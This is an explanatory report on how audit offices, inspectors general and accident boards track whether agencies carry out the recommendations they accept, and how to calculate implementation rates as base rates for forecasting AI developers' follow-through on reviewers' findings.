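# How often organizations carry out the oversight recommendations they accept, and what to expect from AI developers

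## What happens after an organization accepts a recommendation

Oversight bodies such as audit offices and accident investigation boards examine how an organization works and publish recommendations for specific actions it should take. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and inspectors general do similar work from inside the agencies. Together they issue thousands of recommendations a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*. Neither can force an agency to act. The agency replies in writing and usually agrees. It may then carry out the action fully, partly, late or not at all.

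Reviewers later check, or at least ask, whether organizations carried out the recommendations they accepted, so there are long records of the results. The record for AI developers is much shorter. Anyone estimating how likely a developer is to act on a finding it accepts has to rely on the older records from other organizations.

### One recommendation from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an outside reviewer spends a month at an AI developer and finds that engineers can loosen a safety setting, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks requests for help with a weapon, without leaving a record of who changed it or when. Based on this finding, the reviewer recommends that the developer log every change to a safety setting. What happens next at a private company depends on what it has arranged with the reviewer, so the account below is based on governments' written procedures.

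The reviewer first discusses the problem at a closing meeting, which auditors call the exit conference, and then writes a draft. GAO's *How to Get Action on Audit Recommendations* (1991), a manual for government auditors, advises them to address each recommendation to someone with the authority to act on it, to be specific, and to avoid soft wording such as "consideration should be given to". So the reviewer addresses the request for a log, by title, to the vice president who runs the developer's infrastructure.

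The developer then comments on the draft. US agencies generally get between 7 and 30 days to comment on a GAO report, under the White House budget office's revised rules on audit follow-up (Young (2024), *Transmittal of Revised OMB Circular A-50, Audit, Inspection, or Evaluation Follow-Up*). GAO staff consider the agency's comments, revise the draft where they see fit and print the comments in the final report (Mixon, *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up*). The developer might object that automated tests change the setting thousands of times a day, and the reviewer might then narrow the wording to changes in systems that customers use.

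The organization then gives a formal written response. Under Young's circular, an agency that agrees must list its planned actions, where appropriate, and their dates, while one that disagrees must explain why. If the developer answers that the vice president for infrastructure will switch on a permanent log by June 30, the reviewer knows who is responsible for the agreed action and when it is due.

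US officials call this point "resolution", and the circular generally allows 180 days to reach it. The word can mislead outsiders, because a resolved recommendation may not have been carried out. On Ukraine Oversight's *Recommendations Tracker*, a US government site, "open and resolved" describes a recommendation that the agency has agreed to act on but has not finished. Managers can also resolve a recommendation by deciding that no action is necessary.

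After accepting a recommendation, an organization reports its progress over the following months or years. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) recently rewrote its procedures for recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. Under *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026), each agency in the department names a liaison officer, meets NTSB representatives at least quarterly, and reports the status and next steps of every open recommendation in writing by December 1 each year. GAO contacts agencies about its recommendations at least once a year and posts updates in a public database.

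Organizations do not always follow such routines. A 2019 law requires federal agencies to list, in their annual budget papers, every public GAO or inspector general recommendation still open after a year, with a timeline for carrying it out or a justification for refusing. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, checked 19 major agencies. Its *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations* reports that by fiscal year 2022, four complied fully, ten complied in part and five did not comply at all.

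When the developer reports that the log is running, that is self-reported completion, the recipient's own statement that it has done the work. It becomes verified completion once someone else has checked it against evidence. Few auditors would take the recipient's word, according to GAO's manual, which sets a review of plans and documents as the minimum and calls for tests of the more significant actions. A screenshot would show that the developer has a log, while a test would involve changing a setting and checking whether the log recorded it.

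The last step is closure, the decision to stop tracking a recommendation. A recommendation can be closed without being completed. GAO has two closed statuses, implemented and not implemented, and it counts an action as implemented if it meets the spirit of the recommendation. If the developer's existing software already recorded who changed what, that would probably count. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions* lists more closed statuses, including ones for acceptable action, unacceptable action, recommendations replaced by newer ones, and recommendations overtaken by events, as when a company goes out of business.

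In GAO's experience, organizations usually act on a recommendation within the first three years, and the NTSB reports that closing one usually takes several years. One successful NTSB recommendation followed the September 2022 crash of a DHC-3 Otter seaplane near Mutiny Bay, Washington, which killed all ten people aboard. The plane crashed after part of its tail trim mechanism unscrewed in flight. A small lock ring was missing. The board adopted a recommendation on the ring in 2023, and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics fit a new ring whenever they take the mechanism apart. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board closed the recommendation on April 15, 2026.

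### Degrees of agreement

An agreed recommendation is one that the recipient has accepted in writing, in full or in part. Actual replies vary more than this, and Australian practice has names for most types. The table applies four common types to the invented case.

| Reply | What the developer might write | What it has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | "We will log every change by June 30." | The whole action |
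| Partly agreed | "We will log changes to the weapons filter but not to the spam filter." | The part it names |
| Agreed in principle | "We support better record-keeping and will look at options." | Nothing, unless it adds a specific action |
| Noted | "We note this and already take record-keeping seriously." | Nothing |

*Implementation of Recommendations*, a guide for government bodies from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), treats "noting" a recommendation as equivalent to disagreeing with it, because the recipient commits to no change. Agreement in principle is harder to classify. Australia's education department once supported a recommendation "in principle" because the action belonged to state governments, and promised to raise it with them, which is a small commitment but one that can be checked. When ANAO auditors later examined how two agencies had handled recommendations,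 they counted agreement in principle only if it came with a commitment to a specific action. The same rule would suit AI developers. Even plain agreement needs checking, since ANAO has found cases where a department agreed but gave an explanation that amounted to a refusal.

American law allows fewer kinds of response. When the NTSB sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to reply within 90 days, stating whether he or she will adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse. The Secretary must give a timetable for any adoption and reasons for any refusal. In its 2026 order, the department words the third option more gently, saying that its agencies may "identify barriers" that prevent adoption.

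### Why recipients agree to almost everything

Australian agencies agreed to 152 of the 165 recommendations (92 percent) in ANAO's 2020–21 performance audits. They fully agreed with more than 90 percent of recommendations in every year from 2019–20 to 2023–24, according to ANAO's *2023–24 performance audit outcomes*. ANAO's *Snapshot* of 2024–25 reports 96 percent for that year.

Agencies and auditors reach much of this agreement before publication. Agencies see the proposed recommendations while the audit is being finished, and ANAO says disagreement is rare because the two sides work through the issues first. GAO's manual also discourages auditors from making recommendations that the recipient lacks the legal power or money to carry out. Auditors may therefore have dropped or changed the recommendations most likely to be refused before an agency formally agrees.

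The other reason is that agreeing takes little work at first. An organization that refuses a recommendation must write an argument, which the auditor will usually print beside the finding. At the US transport department, staff must also report serious disagreements with the NTSB to the department's policy office. An organization that agrees needs a plan, and it gets credit before carrying the plan out. The NTSB classifies a recommendation as "Open—Acceptable Response" when the recipient describes a planned action that would comply once completed. The work comes later and may fall to a different manager.

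Agreeing to a recommendation can create an obligation. In Australia, an agreed response that goes before Parliament is a formal commitment to carry out the action, and auditors sometimes return to check whether the agency did. But a forecaster can't learn much from agreement when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that recipients agree to 95 of every 100 recommendations and eventually carry out 70. Even if all 70 were among the 95, the completion rate for agreed recommendations would be 70 ÷ 95, or about 74 percent. Learning that the recipient had agreed would therefore raise the forecast by less than four percentage points.

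### Three kinds of overseer

Legislative auditors such as GAO and ANAO report to a legislature on government bodies. They address their recommendations to departments and agencies, often through the person in charge, and rely on the legislature for influence. The head of a US agency must tell Congress within 180 days what the agency has done or plans to do about a GAO recommendation. If the agency does nothing, Congress can hold hearings, write the recommendation into law or withhold money. Nevada has gone further than most, with statutes that allow the state to withhold funds from an agency in extreme cases. According to GAO, even this sanction enforces only the duty to plan for implementation, not implementation itself.

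Inspectors general are independent auditors and investigators inside government agencies, and they mostly address their own agency's managers. Every six months they report to Congress, through the agency head, and must identify significant recommendations on which the agency has not completed corrective action. They can also report serious or flagrant problems to the agency head, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. The Congressional Research Service counts over 12,000 open recommendations from inspectors general and more than 5,000 from GAO.

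Accident investigation boards find the causes of accidents and recommend changes, usually without power to order them. The NTSB, an American board, has issued over 15,800 recommendations since 1967. Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* states, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." The NTSB writes to whoever is best placed to fix the problem, which can mean a regulator, a manufacturer, an airline or a labor union. Its record is especially relevant to AI developers because it sends recommendations to private companies as well as regulators.

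It is unclear whether private recipients must respond to NTSB recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, states on its website that recipients must respond formally but need not carry out the recommendation (FAA). However, the U.S. Code requires a response within 90 days only from the Secretary of Transportation. The NTSB asks all other recipients to reply within 90 days too, and it has a closed status for recommendations that never received a reply. When a recipient stalls, the board can mark the response unacceptable in a public database, and it can repeat the recommendation if a later investigation finds the same hazard.

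### Accepted findings and voluntary commitments

AI developers also make promises that no reviewer asked for. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that an organization has no legal duty to make. For example, the developer in the invented case could have announced, without any review, that it would "maintain strong records of changes to our safety systems". This promise would cover the same subject as the recommendation, but the company would have chosen the wording and could later decide what counts as strong. There may also be no person responsible for keeping the promise, no deadline, and nobody whose job is to follow up.

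An accepted finding has two advantages over a voluntary commitment. Someone outside the organization wrote it in response to a specific defect, and normally someone keeps it on a list until there is a reason to close it. The second advantage can be weak at a company, because a hired reviewer may finish the contract and leave, whereas GAO remains in place to follow up. An accepted finding that no one tracks is much like a voluntary commitment, though its wording is usually still easier to check.

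### Base rates and the question for AI developers

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters start from the base rate and adjust for whatever is unusual about the new case. If recipients finished 70 of 100 comparable recommendations within two years, a forecast for the next one starts at 70 percent. The hard part is choosing the reference class. Federal agencies offer thousands of cases, but unlike AI developers, they answer to a legislature that controls their budgets. Past cases from AI developers are the closest match, but there are few of them. A sensible forecaster uses both groups and states how much weight each one gets.

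The forecast should estimate the probability of verified completion within 12 months and within 24 months of the day an AI developer accepts a recommendation in writing. If the developer accepts only part of a recommendation, only that part counts. A different action counts as completion if it meets the same purpose, as it does at GAO. Partly finished work does not count, nor does closing a recommendation for a reason other than completion.

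Verified completion is less likely than completion alone, because the developer must do the work and an outsider must confirm it in time. For illustration, if the developer had a 70 percent chance of doing the work, and an outsider had a 50 percent chance of confirming it once done, the forecast would be 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. A developer could have its log running by the tenth month and still count as a miss at the twelfth if the reviewer's contract ended in the sixth and nobody else checked.

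## How implementation rates are calculated and why they differ

Colorado agencies and other audited bodies carried out 94 percent of the recommendations they accepted, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Annual Report* (2025). The federal figure is 77 percent, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Department of Homeland Security. The two offices count different things, so the gap doesn't show that Colorado's agencies are more diligent. Each office chooses which recommendations to include in its rate, which ones count as done and how long to wait before counting.

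### The cohort rate

For forecasting, the most useful version is the cohort rate, which follows all the recommendations from one period for the same length of time:

R(t) = C(t) ÷ N

N is the number of recommendations in the cohort, and C(t) is the number that recipients completed within time t of the day the auditor issued each one. Suppose an auditor issued 200 recommendations in 2022, and recipients completed 80 within one year and 120 within two. Then R(1) is 40 percent and R(2) is 60 percent. A rate published without its t is hard to use because the same cohort produces both numbers.

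An office can calculate R(2) only when its youngest recommendation is two years old. The rate also depends on the date from which the two years are counted. The forecast for AI developers counts from the day the developer accepts a recommendation, but a US agency may take 180 days after a report to settle its response, so a rate measured 24 months after issue may cover only 18 months of work after acceptance.

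Some recommendations stop making sense before anyone carries them out. GAO closed one recommendation to Homeland Security about a chemical plant security program because the program's legal authority had expired, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). An office can leave such a case in the cohort as a failure or take it out. If it takes them out, the formula becomes:

R(t) = C(t) ÷ (N − X(t))

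X(t) is the number of recommendations that the auditor has withdrawn as no longer valid by time t. An office that reports the share of recommendations it has "closed" may be counting these as implemented, in which case the share overstates how many were carried out.

### The same 100 recommendations at 45, 65 and 90 percent

Suppose an auditor issues 100 recommendations and looks at all of them two years later. The numbers are invented.

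| Status after two years | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted and done, and the auditor has checked | 45 |
| Accepted and done according to the recipient, but nobody has checked | 20 |
| Accepted and partly done | 16 |
| Accepted but not started | 9 |
| Accepted, then overtaken by events | 4 |
| Refused | 6 |

The auditor could publish any of three rates without misstating a single case.

| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Rate |
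|---|---|---|
| Fully done and checked, out of all issued | 45 ÷ 100 | 45% |
| Fully done, checked or not, out of all issued | (45 + 20) ÷ 100 | 65% |
| Fully or partly done, out of those accepted and still valid | (45 + 20 + 16) ÷ (100 − 6 − 4) | 90% |

The forecast for AI developers uses a fourth rule, which counts only recommendations verified as fully completed and excludes refused ones from the total. With these numbers, the rate is 45 ÷ 94, or 48 percent.

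The rise from 45 to 65 percent depends entirely on who decides that the work is done. Most of the remaining rise comes from how auditors treat partial completion. If an auditor counts partial work as complete, a developer that has logged changes to one safety setting out of ten gets the same credit as one that has logged all ten, while an auditor who gives no partial credit treats nine out of ten the same as none. Neither rule is clearly better, but readers need to know which one the auditor used.

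Leaving out refusals makes little difference to the implementation rate where recipients accept nearly everything, but it can make a large difference elsewhere. In January 2026 the Colorado Office of the State Auditor made 85 cybersecurity recommendations to the Governor's Office of Information Technology, the state's central IT agency. The agency agreed with 18, partly agreed with 30 and rejected 37 (*Cybersecurity Resiliency*, 2026). If it finishes all 48 that it fully or partly accepted, its rate will be 100 percent for accepted recommendations and 56 percent for all of them. When only accepted recommendations count, an organization can raise its rate by refusing those it doesn't expect to finish.

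Offices also differ on what counts as one recommendation. Colorado counts a recommendation with parts A, B and C as three, and a recommendation addressed to two agencies as two. Suppose a reviewer asks an AI developer to log changes to safety settings, keep the logs for a year and have a manager read them monthly, and the developer does only the first two. Colorado would count two of three recommendations as implemented, while an office that counts only whole recommendations would count zero of one.

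Counting parts also gives long, detailed audits more influence over the total. A May 2023 audit of the state IT agency had 12 findings and 77 recommendations, according to the agency's reply to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Audit of Cybersecurity Resiliency at the Governor’s Office of Information Technology* (2024). Those 77 made up about 6 percent of all the recommendations used to calculate the state's 94 percent rate.

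### Colorado's 94 percent

From July 2019 through June 2024, the Colorado Office of the State Auditor made 1,200 recommendations. Recipients agreed or partly agreed with 1,179 of them. On June 30, 2025, the office listed 69 of these as unfinished, so the rate is:

(1,179 − 69) ÷ 1,179 = 1,110 ÷ 1,179 = 94.1 percent

Dividing by all 1,200 recommendations instead would lower it to 92.5 percent.

Colorado uses the stricter rule for partial completion, counting partly implemented recommendations as unfinished. Its tables list 63 of the 69 unfinished recommendations as partly implemented and six as not implemented. An office that gave credit for partial work could have reported a rate of 99.5 percent (1,173 of 1,179) from the same records.

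However, Colorado's 94 percent pools recommendations from five fiscal years, so it is not the rate for a single cohort at a fixed time. Recipients had almost six years to act on the oldest recommendations and about a year or less to act on the newest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recipients finish 60 percent of recommendations after one year, 75 percent after two, 85 percent after three, 90 percent after four and 92 percent after five. Five equal-sized cohorts, aged one to five years, would then have a pooled rate of about 80 percent. Using that rate to forecast implementation after one year would overestimate it by about 20 points. Colorado's 94 percent has the same problem as a forecast of implementation within 12 or 24 months.

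The five-year window also moves forward each year, so a performance audit recommendation from fiscal year 2019 dropped out of the 2025 count whether or not anyone had fully carried it out. Recommendations from financial audits can stay longer because auditors repeat them in later reports, and one on the 2025 list dates from 2014.

#### The grace year

Colorado's audit office gives each recipient a one-year grace period. During that year, the office reports the recommendation as implemented unless the recipient claims to have finished and auditors find that it hasn't. As a result, an agency that does nothing and makes no claim counts as a success for a year, while one that claims to have finished before it has can count as a failure.

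The rule may affect the 94 percent, because some recommendations in the cohort were less than seven months old when the office counted on June 30, 2025. The cohort's last fiscal year ended on June 30, 2024, but the office assigns some recommendations to the fiscal year under audit, and the audit report comes out later. The main financial audit for fiscal 2024, the Statewide Single Audit, came out in March 2025, and the audit of agencies' cash reserves came out in December 2024, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The cohort includes recommendations from both.

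Whether the rule raised the rate depends on when the office starts the grace year. If it starts at publication, the office should have counted most of these new recommendations as done. But its unfinished list includes 12 from the two audits it dates to fiscal 2024. Two of the 12 had deadlines a month after the count, so the agency probably had not yet claimed to have finished them. This suggests the office starts the grace year earlier, perhaps at the end of the fiscal year under audit. In that case, the grace year had just expired and the rule had little or no effect.

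If the year does start at publication, a rough estimate can bound how much the larger of the two audits could inflate the state's rate. The following year's audit, the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Statewide Single Audit, Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 2025* (2026), made 105 recommendations, and agencies accepted 101 of them at least in part. Suppose the fiscal 2024 audit added 100 recommendations to the cohort. The office listed 24 from that audit as unfinished, so it would have counted the other 76 as done. If agencies had finished none of those 76, the state's rate would be (1,110 − 76) ÷ 1,179, or about 88 percent. That assumption is extreme, and the true effect is probably much smaller.

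#### How much depends on self-reports

Colorado's auditors decide whether a recommendation has been implemented by reviewing what the recipient reports and doing follow-up work "as needed". The published 94 percent implementation rate does not separate the recommendations they checked from those they accepted based only on the recipient's report.

The statewide report listed only 14 recommendations from the May 2023 cybersecurity audit as unfinished on June 30, 2025. In a follow-up published two months later, the Colorado Office of the State Auditor found 61 unfinished on the same date. Auditors asked for evidence of what the IT agency had done on 71 of the audit's 77 recommendations, and judged 10 fully implemented, 53 partly implemented and 8 not implemented.

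Adding the other 47 to the statewide list gives a corrected estimate, which is not the auditor's own figure:

69 + 47 = 116 unfinished, and (1,179 − 116) ÷ 1,179 = 90.2 percent

The estimate assumes that both reports track the same items and that every other status in the statewide report is right. It may slightly understate the IT agency's progress, since many of the auditors' objections were about missing documents and the agency may have done more than it could prove. But nobody has checked the rest of the state's self-reports this thoroughly. It would be wrong to apply the IT agency's results to other agencies, because the IT agency already had an unusually long list of unfinished work.

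The correction also reverses the trend. Colorado reported that the unfinished share fell from 8 percent in 2024 to 6 percent in 2025, but with the 47 missing items restored, the 2025 share is almost 10 percent. The IT agency accounts for all of the reported improvement, because its unfinished items fell from 76 to 22 while other agencies' rose from 34 to 47. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor notes that the same agency was the main reason for the high unfinished shares in 2021 and 2024. The office's next report, covering status as of June 30, 2026, is due in December 2026 and should show whether the office has put the missing items back on the list.

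### Why an open stock looks worse than a cohort

Auditors also publish lists of unfinished recommendations. The share of these that recipients complete in a year is usually far lower than a cohort rate. GAO's July 2026 letter to Homeland Security includes both kinds of figure. The department had carried out 86 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier. But of the 39 "priority" recommendations open in May 2025, it had carried out only five, or 13 percent, by July 2026.

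The stock was also no smaller at the end. GAO closed two of the 39 because they were no longer valid and added seven new ones:

39 − 5 − 2 + 7 = 39

A reader who compared only the two totals would conclude that nothing had happened.

The 86 percent and the 13 percent describe different groups of recommendations over different periods. The 86 percent covers everything GAO recommended to the department five years earlier, including easy items that the department finished quickly. By May 2025, those items were no longer on the list of open recommendations. Any such list consists mostly of new items and difficult old ones.

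An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An auditor issues 100 recommendations at the start of each year for five years. In each batch, recipients carry out the 80 easy recommendations within the first year and two of the 20 hard ones in each later year.

| Age of batch at the end of year five | Finished | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 | 20 |
| 2 years | 82 | 18 |
| 3 years | 84 | 16 |
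| 4 years | 86 | 14 |
| 5 years | 88 | 12 |

The five-year cohort rate is 88 percent. The open stock is 80 recommendations, and during the next year recipients will finish two from each batch, or 10 in all, which is 12.5 percent of the stock. Recipients behaved the same way throughout. The two rates differ only because recipients finished the easy recommendations and the hard ones accumulated in the stock.

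This is only part of the explanation for Homeland Security. GAO gives priority status to recommendations that could, for example, save large sums or fix serious mismanagement, and such big changes may take longer than ordinary ones even when the recommendations are new. A recommendation can also leave the priority list without being completed, as one Homeland Security recommendation did when GAO removed its priority status in the 2025 update.

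The share completed also changes a lot from year to year. By August 2024, Homeland Security had carried out 16 of the 42 priority recommendations that GAO had identified in June 2023, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024). That is 38 percent in 14 months, almost three times the share it completed in the same length of time after May 2025. The Defense Department completed 15 of 90, or 17 percent, in about a year, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) for that department. With so few cases, a few large projects finishing in the same year can change the result.

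The number of open recommendations is an even weaker guide to performance. The Department of Homeland Security had 448 open GAO recommendations in May 2025 (39 priority items and 409 others) and 507 in July 2026. The increase could mean that the department implemented recommendations more slowly, that GAO issued more of them, or both.

A cohort rate is useful for forecasting whether an organization will complete a recommendation it has just accepted. For a recommendation that has been open for years, the record of similar old items is a better guide. In the invented example, a new recommendation has an 80 percent chance of being completed within a year, while one that has already been open for a year has a 10 percent chance of being completed in the next. A cumulative rate, such as the NTSB's for its whole history, suits neither case well because it includes recommendations that organizations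 have had decades to complete.

### A checklist for reading a published rate

1. Is it a cohort or an open stock? A low completion rate for a list of old, unfinished items does not mean that recipients ignore most new ones.
2. How old was each recommendation at the count? If the office pools several years, look for results by year before forecasting 12 or 24 months ahead.
3. Does the denominator include refusals? If not, find out how many there were and recalculate.
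4. Does partial completion count? Where the office lists partial cases separately, work out the rate both ways.
5. Is a recommendation with five parts one case or five? Check whether a single long audit supplies a large share of the total.
6. Where did the withdrawn, replaced and expired items go? Don't read "closed" as "done".
7. How does the office treat items that are too new to judge? Compare the publication dates of its audits with the date of the count.
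8. Who decided that the work was complete, and how many cases did an outsider check? If the office doesn't give a number, treat the rate as largely self-reported.
9. Has a later audit contradicted any of the results? Search for follow-up reports on the recipients with the most recommendations, since one of them can change the total.

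## Rates at legislative auditors and inspectors general

By the end of fiscal 2026, US federal agencies had carried out 78 percent of the recommendations that GAO issued five years earlier, up from 77 percent a year before, according to GAO's *Performance*, a summary of its annual results. Few published rates are as useful to a forecaster, because GAO tracks a whole year's recommendations for a fixed period, issues many of them (1,833 new ones in fiscal 2025), and has its own staff decide whether an agency has carried out a recommendation.

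Audit offices elsewhere report implementation rates from 39 to 94 percent. For inspectors general, the main published figures are counts of reports, closures and open items, which don't provide a comparable rate.

### GAO's rate over time

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* defines the fiscal 2025 rate as the share of recommendations GAO made in fiscal 2020 that agencies had fully carried out by September 30, 2025. GAO issued those recommendations throughout the year, so they were five to six years old by then, or about five and a half on average. The definition does not exclude recommendations that agencies rejected, so the rate is not limited to those they accepted.

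Until fiscal 2024, GAO allowed four years instead of five. The table matches each published rate to the year GAO made the recommendations.

| Fiscal year of the count | Fiscal year of the recommendations | Years allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 | 77% |
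| 2026 | 2021 | 5 | 78% |

The 70 and 77 percent figures both describe GAO's fiscal 2020 recommendations, counted first after four years and again after five, so the increase does not show a recovery.

One recommendation from that batch concerned a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) guide to disaster grants. In September 2020, GAO reported that the guide did not explain where or how to report suspected fraud. GAO recommended adding this information, and FEMA released the updated guide in January 2025. Based on these dates, the recommendation counts as not implemented in the 70 percent figure but as implemented in the 77 percent figure.

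GAO says it lengthened the window because agencies keep working on recommendations after the fourth year. In its historical data, the fifth year added four percentage points on average, so GAO projected 74 percent for fiscal 2025. The batch gained seven points instead. The pandemic began while GAO was issuing these recommendations and may have delayed work that agencies later caught up on, though that is a guess. More generally, GAO attributes slow progress to the government's problems becoming more complex and often involving several agencies.

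Whether agencies have improved depends on what the earlier batches' rates would have been after five years. Adding the usual four points to the rates for 2020 through 2023 gives 79 to 81 percent. By that rough estimate, the latest two rates are slightly lower than the earlier ones. The decline may go back further, since *GAO* (Edwards 2026), a news item about fiscal 2015, gives an average rate of 80 percent for that time.

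Adding the extra year made GAO's 80 percent target about four percentage points easier to reach, but GAO did not raise the target. It has missed the target in both years since and has set the same one for fiscal 2027.

### What GAO accepts as proof

GAO's policies require its staff to verify an agency's reported actions and document what they find. For the yearly update, due by September 30, they may interview officials, collect documents, check the agency's databases or get information from its inspector general. If they conclude that the agency has finished, a senior executive on the audit team and a separate GAO office responsible for audit quality review the decision.

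This is much stronger than self-reporting, but the quality of the evidence can still vary. Interviews and database checks are both acceptable methods, and the published rate doesn't separate cases by method.

GAO gives no credit for partly carrying out a recommendation. In October 2021, it reported that the Department of Labor had not fully assessed the risk of fraud in unemployment insurance. In fiscal 2025, GAO confirmed that the department had assessed the likelihood and impact of each kind of fraud, set its risk tolerance, examined its existing controls and documented the results. If the department had done everything except set its risk tolerance, GAO would probably have left the recommendation open.

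GAO calls its rate conservative because of this rule. The window also makes the rate conservative, because it excludes work that agencies finish after the deadline. In 2016, GAO recommended that the Department of Education set minimum opening hours for student loan call centers, after finding that borrowers in the Pacific time zone had trouble getting through. The department set them in October 2024. In October 2014, GAO recommended that the White House budget office include tax breaks in its inventory of federal programs, and the office added them in January 2025. These cases show that agencies can carry out a recommendation years after it seemed abandoned, but GAO picked them to show its achievements, so they don't show how common such delays are.

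### Estimating the rate after one and two years

The forecast for AI developers covers 12 and 24 months, but GAO's annual measure has no figure for either. The estimates below, which are not GAO's, give a rough range based on the fiscal 2020 batch.

A low estimate assumes that agencies finish the same share of the remaining recommendations each year. The batch was about 4.5 years old, on average, when 70 percent were done and 30 percent were not. The share done after two years would then be:

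1 − 0.30^(2 ÷ 4.5) = 41 percent

The same formula gives 77 percent at 5.5 years, the rate GAO later found. Its estimates for the early years are still probably too low, because agencies tend to finish the easy recommendations first. They could be too high only if agencies usually start slowly, for example because they must wait for the next budget.

A high estimate works backward from the fifth year. Agencies have typically gained four points in that year, and they probably gained more in each earlier year, when more easy work remained. If they had gained only four points a year from the second year on, the rate at two years would have been:

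70 − (2.5 × 4) = 60 percent

About 41 to 60 percent of GAO's recommendations are probably complete after 24 months, and 50 percent is a reasonable middle figure. The same two calculations for 12 months give 23 and 56 percent, a range too wide to be much help. Both ranges include recommendations that agencies refused. If agencies refused five in every 100 and carried out none of those, the 24-month middle figure for accepted recommendations would rise from 50 to 53 percent (50 ÷ 95).

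The size of GAO's list offers a separate check. When a list stays about the same length, the average time an item spends on it equals the number of items divided by the number added each year. GAO had more than 4,800 unfinished recommendations in May 2023, according to GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023), and the Congressional Research Service's count of more than 5,000 is close to that. With 1,833 additions a year, the average is:

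5,000 ÷ 1,833 = 2.7 years

A few very old items raise this average, so the typical recommendation leaves the list sooner. That fits with roughly half being finished after two years, although some leave because GAO gives up on them.

Recommendations still unfinished after four years are unlikely to be completed in any given year after that. Of every 100 in a typical batch, about 30 reach that point, and agencies complete four of those 30, or 13 percent, in the fifth year. For the fiscal 2020 batch, the figure was seven of 30, or 23 percent.

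GAO's reports on duplication and waste in federal programs point to a similar pace. By March 2025, 1,460 of the 2,049 recommendations GAO had made to agencies and Congress in these reports since 2011 were fully complete, which left 589. A year later the number complete had risen to 1,538, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. Even if all 78 newly completed recommendations came from those 589, that is 13 percent in a year. Homeland Security completed the same share of its priority recommendations between May 2025 and July 2026.

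### Different agencies under the same rule

GAO also calculates the five-year rate for individual agencies. In the fiscal 2025 count, the rate for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was 88 percent. NASA Watch's *Government Accountability Office* quotes a GAO letter that gives NASA's rate as 72 percent, and the website Legis1 reports 67 percent for the Defense Department.

| Agency | Carried out after five years | Open GAO recommendations |
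|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 88% | 217 (May 2026) |
| Homeland Security | 86% | 507 (July 2026) |
| All agencies | 77% | More than 5,000 |
| NASA | 72% | 46 (July 2026) |
| Defense | 67% | More than 1,300 (May 2025) |

NASA has by far the fewest open recommendations, but its implementation rate is below average. VA has nearly five times as many open recommendations, yet its rate is 16 percentage points higher. According to MyMilitaryBenefits, 30 of VA's open recommendations are priority items.

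NASA's gap from the average may be partly chance. If GAO made 40 recommendations to NASA in fiscal 2020, a hypothetical but plausible number, completing two more would have raised NASA's rate from 72 to 77 percent. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Defense Department's gap, because the department receives many more recommendations. If it received 300, also a hypothetical number, it would have had to complete 30 more to reach the average.

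The Defense Department also shows how a long-run total can make an organization's record look better than it is. GAO has closed more than 8,300 recommendations to the department since 2002, and more than 1,300 were open in May 2025. Dividing the closed recommendations by the total gives 86 percent (8,300 ÷ 9,600), well above the five-year rate of 67 percent. The larger figure includes recommendations that GAO closed without seeing them carried out, and the department has had more than two decades to finish the oldest.

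Rates by subject have the same weakness. As of August 2025, agencies had implemented about 84 percent of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010. These recommendations are closer than most to what an outside reviewer might ask of an AI developer, but agencies had had 15 years to act on the oldest, so the figure can't support a 24-month forecast. The rate was lower for GAO's pandemic work. Only a little over half of the 484 recommendations it had made to agencies and Congress since 2020 were complete by March 2025, when none was much more than five years old.

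### Inspectors general

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) coordinates the work of more than 70 federal inspectors general. According to its *Annual Report to the President and Congress*, they issued 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports in fiscal 2025. The annual report's statistical tables cover prosecutions, suspended contractors, disciplined employees and money, but not how many recommendations agencies accepted, completed or left open.

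CIGIE credits audit recommendations with $45 billion in potential savings, but this figure doesn't measure money actually saved. It combines $22.9 billion that auditors thought agencies could use better with $22.1 billion in spending they questioned. Agencies can still disagree with the recommendations, or agree and not carry them out.

Individual offices publish more, though often in a form that can't be used to calculate an implementation rate. The VA inspector general made 333 recommendations and closed 481 between October 2025 and March 2026, according to VA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The ratio of 144 percent isn't an implementation rate, and most of the closed recommendations probably came from earlier periods. The figures show only that the office's backlog shrank, by 148 if it reopened none.

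VA OIG's public database, *All Reports*, separates "Closed-Implemented" recommendations from "Closed-Not Implemented" ones. A reader could calculate a cohort rate by counting the first group by hand, report by report. The semiannual total of 481 closed recommendations doesn't make that distinction, although the inspector general writes that staff closed them on evidence of VA's progress in carrying them out.

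The official performance measures of the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), do not cover whether its recommendations are implemented. TIGTA's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* states that 77 percent of its reports in fiscal 2025 contained recommendations, which is the same percentage as GAO's but measures something different.

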